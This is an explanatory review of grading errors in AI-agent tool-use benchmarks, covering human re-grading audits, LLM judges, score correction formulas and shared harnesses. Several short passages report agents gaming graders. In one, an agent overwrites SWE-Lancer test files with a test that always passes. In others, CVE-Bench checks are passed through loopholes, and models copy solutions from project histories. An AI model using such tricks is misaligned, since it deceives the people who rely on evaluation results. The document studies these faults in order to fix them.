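Much of the drop probably comes from the fourth step, which was meant to make the tasks harder. Keren and colleagues tested two agents on airline and retail tasks before and after this step, with the sequences unchanged. Success rates fell by 36% to 55% in relative terms. Gemini 3 Flash's total drop in those domains was 50% to 53% with the same simulated customer, so the added difficulty could account for most or all of it.

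The comparison can't rule out some effect from unfamiliar sequences. Before the fourth step, the customer's instructions were deliberately clear and detailed, which could have offset any difficulty with a new sequence. Length also matters. When Keren and colleagues divided tasks by the length of the tool sequence, success was 30% lower on average in the longer half. To isolate familiarity, an experiment would need to compare new and familiar sequences of the same length, with equally clear requests.

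Invalid tasks may also have lowered scores, although the evidence suggests their effect was small. Keren and colleagues tested their solvability check on original τ²-bench tasks that other researchers had reviewed. Judging by their figures, the check missed about two of 17 faulty tasks, both in retail. They also examined all 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid.

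## Human re-grading of tool-use benchmarks: strict matching against language-model judges

Replacing a strict grader with an LLM judge often reduces false fails but adds false passes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) graded 2,160 τ²-bench conversations with both the official grader and an LLM judge. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the official grader failed. On a sample that people also graded, the official grader was right much more often than the judge. LLM judges do better when they only have to decide whether an answer contains a particular fact or number.

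### Experts re-grade 496 runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts re-grade runs from four benchmarks. BFCL and τ²-bench rely mainly on strict checks, while LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas use LLM judges. Agents in the latter two reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. The experts spent about 11 minutes on each run and resolved disagreements through adjudication. The intervals below are calculated from the audit's counts.

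| Benchmark | Grader | Agent | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and text checks | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% (6–17%) |
| BFCL V4 | Call and state comparison | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% (15–26%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, fact by fact | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% (8–22%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge, whole task | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% (22–40%) |
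| All | | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The strict graders were wrong on 51 of 312 runs (16%), and the language-model judges were wrong on 41 of 184 (22%). The tasks differ too much to conclude that judges are worse, but these results do not support the idea that using a judge fixes grading errors.

The direction of the grading errors matters as much as their number. On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were false fails and three were false passes, so the agent's score was about 4.5 points too low. The faults that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe on BFCL mostly cause good runs to be marked as failures, while those on the benchmarks with language-model judges include passes for unfinished work.

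Each benchmark's error rate comes from a single agent, and an agent that behaves differently could trigger different errors. The audit covers every LiveMCPBench task but only 89 of MCP-Atlas's 1,000, and 40% of the runs come from BFCL. The 18.5% total describes this mix of benchmarks and shouldn't be applied to tool-use benchmarks in general.

### Four kinds of wrong verdict

**Over-strict state matching.** The official grader failed 25 of a set of 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations and labelled 20 of those failures as mismatches in the final state of a simulated service. That label covers both agents that left out a required action and agents whose results differed by a punctuation mark. Suppose a user asks for a support ticket about a flat tyre. The reference ticket says "Flat tyre." and the agent writes "Flat tyre". A person would accept the agent's ticket, but the run fails because the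 full stop is missing.

BFCL fails a whole conversation if any turn fails. An agent that saves a file in the wrong folder on one turn and moves it to the right one on the next therefore fails, even though the file ends up in the right place. Vaghasiya and colleagues count such cases as grader errors. That seems fair for a misplaced file, but less fair for a mistaken share purchase that the agent later reverses.

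In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of her other upcoming flights. The agent correctly changed the database and added the two remaining bookings, $402 and $306, to get $708. The grader used a substring check and failed the run because the answer did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights she was cancelling. An LLM judge given the same wrong total would probably have failed the run too. The audit lists this as a retail task although it is about flights, so its description of the τ²-bench sample may not be exact.

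**Credit for unfinished work.** In an example Im gives from τ²-bench's retail tasks, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order, and the agent drafted it. Im had added a safeguard in which another model checks each change before it is made. This model rejected the draft five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The tool result included the order's status, but the status began at character 950 and the model received only the first 800 characters. The conversation ended politely with the order unchanged. The LLM judge passed it, although the official grader failed it.

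Strict graders can also credit work that an agent hasn't done. In another τ²-bench task, the customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred her to a human without processing either return. This left the database unchanged, which matched the reference database, so the run passed for the same reason as the agent that does nothing.

### LiveMCPBench scores from 57.9% to 76.8%

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 527 tools and 95 everyday tasks, such as checking the news or analysing a spreadsheet. It uses an LLM judge because the correct answers can change from day to day and there are many ways to reach them. The judge receives the task, a list of "key points" that a successful run must satisfy, the agent's tool calls and the tool descriptions, then marks the run as a success or a failure.

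Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily mistake this variation for progress.

The spread does not measure the judge's inconsistency alone, because three things changed each time:

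- The agent attempted every task again.
- A language model wrote a new list of key points for each task.
- The judge graded the new attempt against the new list.

The spread is also very large for a fixed set of tasks. If every task were an independent coin toss with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation of the score would be about 4.7 points, and 23 runs would typically span about 18 points. Scores on real tasks should vary less, since an agent nearly always passes the easy ones and rarely passes the hardest. Either most results were close to random, or something affected many tasks at once, such as an outage in an online service.

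Some of the instability comes from the software used in the audit. Mo and colleagues supplied checked key points for every task and used DeepSeek-V3 as the default judge. The audited version, which runs in a program called OpenBench, writes new key points each time and uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Mo and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people on only about 75% of runs, compared with about 80% for DeepSeek-V3. However, most of the judges they tried agreed with people more often when a model wrote the key points. Having a model write the key points once and reusing them would keep that benefit and remove one source of variation.

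Changing only the judge has a smaller effect on MCP-Atlas scores. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade the same runs by 20 models. Each model's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. The average pass rate across all the models was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second with the Gemini judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6. Bandi and colleagues sensibly treat small score differences among the top models as uncertainty in the grading.

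### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses fixed rules to check what the agent changed and reserves an LLM judge for qualities that rules can't test. Across 70 tasks and six models, its verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. In the other 19, Tool-Veritas failed runs that the experts had passed.

This result looks much better than those of the four audited benchmarks, but the Tool-Veritas runs were easier to grade. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The researchers also designed the benchmark they were testing, and they acknowledge that the different tasks and models rule out a controlled comparison.

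The remaining errors also fall unevenly on the models:

| Model | Passed by experts (of 70) | Passed by Tool-Veritas (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66 | 62 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 62 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 37 |

The experts graded Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 as equally good, but Tool-Veritas put them nearly six points apart. It also created a gap of the same size between GLM-5 and GPT-4o-mini. Even a grader with 95.5% agreement can produce a spurious ranking when the models are this close.

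### One set of conversations, four graders

Im compared graders on identical conversations, so neither the tasks nor the agents can explain the differences. The 2,160 conversations came from 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, each run 24 times with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. Some runs included safeguards like the one that blocked the order change. Four graders scored every conversation:

- **The official grader** compared the result with τ²-bench's stored answers.
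- **An LLM judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls, without the stored answers or the company's policy.
- **The same judge with the policy** also received the full policy document.
- **A simple rule** checked whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change.

The rule requires one stored fact per task and no model calls. If a task requires a change, any successful change passes, even a wrong one.

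#### Consistency without correctness

Im had the judge without the policy grade each of the 2,160 conversations twice. Its two verdicts matched on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the official grader on only 56.2%.

The judge was consistent largely because it passed almost everything. It passed 2,065 of the 2,160 conversations, or 95.6%. These were 1,136 of the 1,153 that the official grader passed and 929 that the official grader failed. A program that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with itself 100% of the time and with the official grader 53.4% of the time, only slightly below the judge's 56.2%.

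Repeating a judgement shows how much it varies at random, but doesn't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague graded a sample of 120 conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing data. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations.

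The official grader agreed with the human graders on whether the task was handled correctly 81.8% of the time. The simple rule agreed with them 76.6% of the time, the language-model judge with the policy 62.2%, and the judge without it 58.4%. Passing everything would have given 56.8% agreement.

#### Stronger judges and forbidden changes

Im then tried two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 120 conversations. The judges in the next table received the full conversations, whereas the first experiment shortened long ones. The false-pass and false-fail rates (*a* and *b* in the earlier formula) are calculated from Im's figures for task correctness.

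The last two columns are counts. The human graders found 11 forbidden changes, which are changes that the task did not call for and that the graders judged wrong. They found no fault in 55 conversations.

| Grader | False-pass rate *a* | False-fail rate *b* | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Faultless conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
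| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| Official grader | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

In one of the forbidden changes, an airline customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The judge passed the agent because the customer got what she wanted and the conversation ended pleasantly.

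Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the two smaller judges, although it still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 faultless conversations. The policy made almost no difference to the smaller judges. An evaluator who tested only whether the judge caught violations would have concluded that the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol perfect.

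The rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counts a change as forbidden only if the task did not call for one, which is what the rule checks. A fairer test uses all 53 conversations in which the human graders judged the decision about changing data to be wrong. The official grader marked 40 of these as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy marked 34, and the rule marked 24. GPT-4.1 mini marked between six and nine, depending on its input. Most of the rule's misses were changes that the task called for but that the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

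None of the graders could tell whether an agent had followed the policy. A program that always answered "yes" would have agreed with the people 68.8% of the time, and each of the four original graders agreed with them less often than that. The two people also found the question difficult, and at first agreed with each other on only 65% of the conversations.

The sample is small, and one of the two human graders was the study's author. All the judges and agents came from OpenAI, and the agents were 2025 models well behind current ones. The exact rates may not carry over to other judges. But GPT-4.1 mini also graded the audited version of LiveMCPBench, so benchmarks do use weak judges like this one.

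### Narrower questions for the judge

Judges agree with people more often when the question is narrower. *ShellBench* (2026) grades 90 of its 100 everyday tasks with an LLM judge, which decides whether short statements are true or false. The judge agreed with human annotators on 250 of 278 such decisions, or 89.9%. The annotators confirmed 186 of its 198 pass verdicts but only 64 of its 80 fail verdicts, so the fail verdicts need more checking. The comparison covers single statements, so the error rate for whole tasks is unknown and could be higher.

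*LiveMCP-101* (2025) reports close agreement between a language-model judge and human experts when the judge mainly has to handle differences in format. For six models, Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) exceeded 0.85 for final results and 0.78 for the steps taken.

MCP-Atlas also breaks each task into facts, 4.7 on average, and its judge checks whether the final answer states them. Bandi and colleagues store a reference trajectory for every task but don't use it to decide whether a run passes, so an agent can take any path. This removes the single-path problem, but the grading is somewhat lenient. A run passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit, so an answer to a task with four facts can get one completely wrong and still pass. The final answer alone also doesn't show whether the agent found a fact with a tool or guessed it.

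### A strict grader with a lenient second look

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by giving an LLM judge only the runs that a strict grader has rejected. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) tested this on 153 data-analysis questions, each with a single numeric answer. The agent was LAMBDA, a data-analysis system that writes and runs code.

The strict stage extracts candidate numbers from the agent's output and accepts one within 2% of the reference. If it finds no match, GPT-4o-mini reads the full output, picks out the number the agent presents as its answer, and accepts it if it is within 3%. Finally, a person reviews every run. The reviewer judged that the agent answered 72 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

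In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted (1 − *b*).

| Grading method | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number in the output | 19 | 0 | 100% | 26% |
| Strict, with a better parser | 62 | 0 | 100% | 86% |
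| Better parser, then GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 0 | 100% | 97% |

The better parser looks for the part of the output that shares the most words with the question. Most of the improvement comes from this ordinary code, and the language model adds only eight more correct answers. None of the 70 accepted answers was a false pass, so the true precision is probably at least 96%.

The human stage has no precision or recall of its own because it supplies the labels. Zheng and Hsu did test a quicker version in which the reviewer saw excerpts of at most 100 characters. Those judgements matched the final label on 136 of the 153 questions (89%), compared with 151 for the combined automatic stages.

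One question asked for the probability that a randomly chosen borrower had a mortgage or owned a home. The agent correctly printed 0.61, then displayed the first rows of a 55-column table. The parser read the wrong part of the output and took the 2 from the instruction `round(probability, 2)`. GPT-4o-mini found 0.61 and passed the run.

These results depended on follow-up prompts. LAMBDA usually ends its replies with suggestions for further analysis, so when the parser found no clear answer, the software prompted the agent for "ONLY the number". These prompts raised the share of runs that the software could grade from 36% to 97%. Part of this improvement came from the agent using the extra turn to do more of the task. On one question, LAMBDA had only displayed the data and asked which column to use, and it calculated the answer after the first follow-up.

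Staged grading works here because each question has one stored number and the answer appears in the text, so GPT-4o-mini only has to find the answer and compare the two. But the method can't give credit for a reasonable alternative analysis that produces a different number. On one question, the agent gave a p-value of 0.006 from a one-sided test, while the reference was 0.012 from a two-sided test. Every stage correctly reported a mismatch, although Zheng and Hsu consider the agent's choice defensible. They studied only one agent, and the single reviewer could see the automatic grades while reading the excerpts.

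The same arrangement would have greatly inflated the scores in Im's study. If GPT-4.1 mini had re-graded the official grader's 1,007 failures, it would have passed 929 of them and raised the overall score from 53% to 96%, whereas people judged that the agents had handled about 57% of the conversations correctly. A second grader that can only turn fails into passes is safe if it rarely accepts a failed run, and evaluators need to measure how often it does so before they add one.

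## Checks that separate format from ability

Six checks would have exposed most of the errors in the cases described so far. Only one, rewording the requests, needs new runs of the model being tested. The others use stored runs, very simple programs or people's time.

### Agents that do nothing or list every answer

An evaluator can test a benchmark's grading by running two short programs in place of an agent. One returns an empty reply to every task, and the other returns everything in the database. If either passes a task, the grader or the reference answer is too weak. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so a score of 40% there means little by itself. Publishing both programs' scores gives readers a baseline, and listing the tasks they pass lets readers recompute every model's score on the rest.

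*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes software that replays τ-bench's reward function and runs BFCL's checker offline. Neither the reward function nor the checker calls a language model, so this check costs little to run. Connecting the software took 196 lines of code for τ-bench and 174 for BFCL, plus about 1,000 lines that all benchmarks share.

Trivial agents, such as one that returns an empty reply, can't reveal false fails, and they miss false passes that take some skill to get. For example, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

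### A known-good call before believing a zero

Before accepting a score of zero, the evaluator should send a correct tool call through the whole system:

1. Save the raw text of some of the model's replies.
2. Choose one that visibly contains a correct call, or write a correct call in the same layout.
3. Pass that text through the parser and confirm that the harness receives a call.
4. Run the tool and confirm that it changes what it should.

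The test call has to be in the format the model uses. In the Qwen2.5-Coder case, the parser had no bug, but the model wrote its calls in a different format from the one the parser expected. A test call in the parser's format would have worked and missed the mismatch.

The fourth step catches faults in the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compares tool descriptions in four benchmarks with what the tools do. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a medical records system, the tool for writing to a record changes nothing, so an agent could call it correctly and then not find the new entry.

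The check takes minutes, but a single call reliably reveals only a parser that loses every call. If a parser loses 2% of calls at random, an evaluator needs about 150 test calls for a 95% chance of seeing one lost. Zhu, Jin and colleagues recommend a more thorough check, in which a program carries out the reference solution to every task. If a reference solution fails, the task or its grader is broken, but other correct solutions might still fail even if it passes.

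### Reworded requests with unchanged answers

This check compares the agent's scores on the original requests with its scores on reworded versions that leave everything the answer depends on unchanged. A drop in the score could come from the agent, the grader or a faulty rewrite. Scoring both sets of runs again with a more tolerant grader helps separate these causes. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% under the strict grader but only from 96% to 94% under the tolerant one. If the tolerant verdicts are right, 13 of the 15 lost points come from grading. The BFCL rewording study did not rescore its runs this way.

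Testing reworded requests alongside the originals at least doubles the number of runs, and a person has to read the rewrites because some of them change the task, as in the email study. The evaluator should also repeat the original requests, since some tasks switch between pass and fail even when the wording stays the same. This comparison will not reveal a fault that affects both versions equally, such as a mismatched parser.

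### The share of runs that were graded

Liu proposes that every leaderboard entry state how many runs reached the grader and count the rest separately. For HAL's general-purpose harness, the entry would have read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". A reader could then work out that accuracy was between 0.30, if all the ungraded runs were failures, and 0.79, if they were all successes. That range is far too wide for comparing harnesses. Liu's re-grading put accuracy at 0.43.

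Benchmark software already has the graded share, meaning the fraction of runs that received a verdict, so reporting it takes a few lines of code, but doing so is still uncommon. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs. Even when the graded share is 100%, some verdicts may be wrong.

### Fixed grader versions and before-and-after tables

Each score should be labeled with the versions of the grading code and tasks that produced it. When either changes, the maintainers can re-grade the stored runs and publish the old and new scores side by side, as τ²-bench did for its banking tasks. Liu adds that the re-grading software should list every task whose verdict changed. It should also stop with an error if too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original calls. This check would have caught the telecom scores that fell by up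 to 82 points.

Re-grading takes little compute when the grader is an ordinary program, but an LLM judge has to read every run again. Keeping the grader at one version makes scores comparable, but it also preserves the grader's bugs, so the scores can still be wrong. Liu also suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside each archive of logs, so that anyone who downloads the archive also gets the list.

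### Human review of both passes and failures

People grade a random sample of the runs the grader passed and another of the runs it failed, without seeing its verdicts. Several of the audits described earlier covered only failures, so they could raise a score but not lower it.

Suppose a grader passes 48.8% of an agent's runs. Reviewers find that 1.6% of the sampled passes are undeserved and that 23.4% of the sampled failures were really successes. The estimated true success rate is

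0.488 × (1 − 0.016) + 0.512 × 0.234 = 0.60.

This check takes the most time of the six. Experts needed 11 minutes per run in the audit of four tool-use benchmarks, and at that rate 100 runs take about 18 hours. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If reviewers find no undeserved passes among 50, the true share could still be about 6%.

Reviewers don't always agree on what caused an error. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examines a data-engineering benchmark. One engineer classified the errors in 660 table columns, and several people then classified a random 50 of those columns. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.85 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault and 0.76 on the exact cause. The audit covered only one agent's failures, partly because each full run of the benchmark takes days and costs hundreds of dollars.

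### Correcting a score

The correction from the first section, with *q* for the observed success rate, *a* for the false-pass rate and *b* for the false-fail rate, is

*s* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

An agent that always failed would score *a*, and one that always succeeded would score 1 − *b*. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.20, scores can range only from 0.02 to 0.80, not from 0 to 1. An observed rate of 0.488 is 60% of the way along that range (0.468 / 0.78), so the true rate is 0.60.

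These are the same runs as in the human-review example, but the 1.6% and 23.4% there are the shares of passes and failures that were wrong, so they can't be used as *a* and *b*. In 1,000 such runs, 400 are true failures, and the grader passes 8 of them, so *a* = 8/400 = 0.02. The 1.6% is the same 8 runs divided by the 488 that passed. Putting 0.016 and 0.234 into the formula would give 0.63 instead of 0.60. The advantage of *a* and *b* is that they can stay the same when a model's success rate changes, whereas the other two shares cannot.

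#### Separate rates for each model

Using the same pair of error rates for different models can make a comparison worse, as it did in Fiedler's biology example. The two models from the first section both truly succeed on 60% of tasks, with false-fail rates of 0.05 and 0.20. If an evaluator uses the average false-fail rate, 0.125, for both, the corrected success rates are 0.653 and 0.547, and the spurious gap grows from 9.0 points to 10.5.

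Applying the same correction to every model always widens the gaps between their scores and leaves their order unchanged, because it divides every gap by the same number, which is below one. An evaluator who suspects that a grader favours one model's style needs a human-graded sample for each model.

#### How the margin of error grows

Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* also enlarges the random error in the score. The table shows the 95% margin for an observed rate near 50% on 200 independent tasks:

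| *a* + *b* | Error multiplied by | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | ±6.9 points |
| 0.22 | 1.28 | ±8.9 points |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | ±13.9 points |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | ±34.6 points |

When *a* + *b* = 1, as with the mismatched parser on BFCL's single-call tasks, the formula divides by zero. The evaluator then can't correct the score statistically and has to fix the parser or go back to the raw text.

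The table treats *a* and *b* as known exactly. When they come from a separate human-graded sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(*q*) + (1 − *s*)² Var(*a*) + *s*² Var(*b*)] / (1 − *a* − *b*)².

With a sample of 50 true successes and 50 true failures, the margin in the worked example grows from ±8.9 to ±12.5 points. Nearly half of the variance then comes from uncertainty about *b*. For an agent that usually succeeds, extra human grading is most useful on successful runs, because those runs determine *b*.

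### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues turned checks like these into a list for benchmark developers and users. They studied 17 benchmarks that major AI companies use or that won conference awards, along with earlier reports of faults. The result has 43 items, by Kang's count, in three parts:

- **Task validity** covers the set-up. Tools have to work, the environment has to start clean for each task, and the agent must not be able to reach the answers.
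- **Outcome validity** depends on the type of grader. Substring matching has to handle negation and lists of every possible answer. State matching has to accept every correct end state and notice changes outside the target.
- **Reporting** covers open code, statistical significance, comparison with baselines, and estimates of the harm done by faults that the developers cannot remove.

The researchers applied the list to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

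The checklist weights every item equally, so a benchmark's total doesn't show how wrong its scores are. A benchmark loses one point for omitting a significance test, and the same for using a grader that accepts a list of every possible answer. The checklist is more useful for finding faults, as its trial on CVE-Bench shows.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and measures the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. WebArena's substring checks have the same flaw, which inflated performance on CVE-Bench by 32.5%.

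Another attack had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly from the same network. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing in trial runs. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

Overall, the revision reduced the overestimation by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The two effects add up to more than 33, so some runs may have benefited from both flaws. Some of the researchers had also built CVE-Bench, so the trial doesn't show how many of these faults an outsider with the list would find.

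### Audits by language models

Many faults are mismatches between two parts of a task that each look fine alone. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis problems, requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The grader searches the answer for one drug's ordinary name, "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

COBA (component-based benchmark auditing) looks for mismatches among a task's user request, tools and environment, expected answer or actions, and scoring rules. It combines fixed rules with a language model's review. Suh and colleagues (2026) presented it in *AgentSuite* at the machine-learning conference ICML. They report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change the outcome of model evaluations.

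*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of a similar tool, BenchGuard, which found the Foscarnet fault. Experts had already identified 24 issues in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks. Using five language models, BenchGuard exactly matched 20 of them (83.3%) for less than $15. It also found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12.

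The 83.3% is a share of known issues. It doesn't show how many of BenchGuard's other findings were false alarms, because the experts may have missed some issues. Tu and colleagues therefore leave the final decision to an expert. They also exclude open-ended conversational agents, where the fault may depend on what a simulated user says.

Automated audits can cover far more tasks than manual ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent gathers a benchmark's files and another inspects them. The system applied the same prompts and fault categories to 168 benchmarks.

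#### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

In SWE-Bench Pro, models have to change real software so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended the benchmark as a replacement for an older one. In July, after an audit by agents and human experts, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

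An automatic filter first examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews followed:

- **Agent review.** Investigator agents ran the tests and inspected the surrounding code several times for each flagged task. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
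- **Human annotation.** Five software engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on lenient tests, which the engineers identified as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Relying on agents alone would therefore have led an evaluator to underestimate false passes in particular.

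Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's estimate but compatible with it, because the range excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The best models had reached 80.3% by the time of the audit, which leaves about 144 failures. If about 219 tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 75 of them. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Subtracting 30% from the maximum score would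 therefore be the wrong correction.

### Should every model use the same harness?

Harnesses differ in their prompts, memory and parsers, so using the same one for every model could make scores comparable. Zhu, Sun and colleagues argued for this in February 2026. They compare it to testing aircraft wings in a wind tunnel, which holds everything except the wing constant, though it doesn't reproduce real flight. Each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and success criteria, but all benchmarks would call the model in the same way and use the same memory format and parser.

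The proposal applies only to comparisons between models. Companies could still build whatever products they like, and a test of a finished product would use that product's own harness. The proposal rules out using a commercial product such as Claude Code as the common harness, because its developers have tuned it for their own model. To keep the standard up to date, the proposal calls for numbered versions, public discussion of changes, and no direct comparison of scores across versions.

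Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, put the idea into practice with seven benchmarks and 15 models. They kept each benchmark's success criteria but replaced its harness with a shared one. Some of the changes were very large:

| Tasks | Model | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
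| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

The first row supports using a common harness. The original harness made models write actions as plain text, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain under the common one came largely from fewer parsing failures. The retail results are harder to accept as better measurements, because GPT-3.5-Turbo scored nearly twice as high as GPT-4o despite being older and generally weaker. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or did not fit the expected format. If so, the common harness introduced the kind of distortion it was meant to remove.

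Other figures in the study support the same conclusion. Parsing errors were DeepSeek-V3.2's most common failure, at 37.8%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 31.6% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, but Keren and colleagues measured 88% on a corrected version of τ²-bench. The corrections and other differences in set-up could explain part of that gap, but probably not all 56 points. On τ-bench's airline tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 10.8% to 38.0%, the same score that an agent gets by doing nothing. GPT-3.5-Turbo took about eight steps per task, so it wasn't idle, and the match may be a coincidence. But without a breakdown by task, a reader can't tell whether it got better at handling customers' requests or only stopped changing the database.

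A shared harness can also change safety results. On Agent-SafetyBench, the grader classed 31.2% of Llama-3.1-70B's interactions as safe under the original harness and 21.0% under the shared one. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because more of the model's actions ran. Parsing failures under the original harness may have made the model look safer by blocking its unsafe calls.

#### When the shared software has a fault

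A fault in a shared harness can affect every benchmark that uses it. HAL's shared software left about half of one harness's airline runs ungraded, and it double-counted model calls in 70 of the 134 runs with logs that Liu examined. Liu calls the cost figures "standardized and still wrong" and cites a warning from HAL's own group that a widely adopted framework gives its default metrics too much influence.

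A common framework gives its many users a reason to find and fix its faults. The Center for AI Safety tests every model on SWE-Bench Pro with one simple harness. During its first large runs, the center found several problems in the underlying software and contributed fixes, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

*AgentBeats* raises a different objection, that fixed harnesses test agents under conditions unlike real use. It proposes standardising only the messages between the test and the agent, so each agent keeps its own harness. This suits comparisons between complete agents, but the harness would still affect any comparison of the models inside them.

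Harness effects vary in size. Liu cites earlier work on coding agents in which switching harnesses changed the verdict on about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs before they can attribute a difference to the harness.

Testing models in a shared harness shows which one does best in that harness. The result is more general only if the models keep the same order when the format changes, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol changed order when they switched from JSON to Python calls. It is safer to test each model twice, once in a shared harness and once in a harness that suits it. If the two tests rank the models differently, neither ranking should count as a ranking of ability.

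### What benchmark papers disclose

Evaluators who don't use a common harness can instead describe the one they used. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that every benchmark report identify the model and the harness configuration, including any changes during a run, which is much more than reports currently provide.

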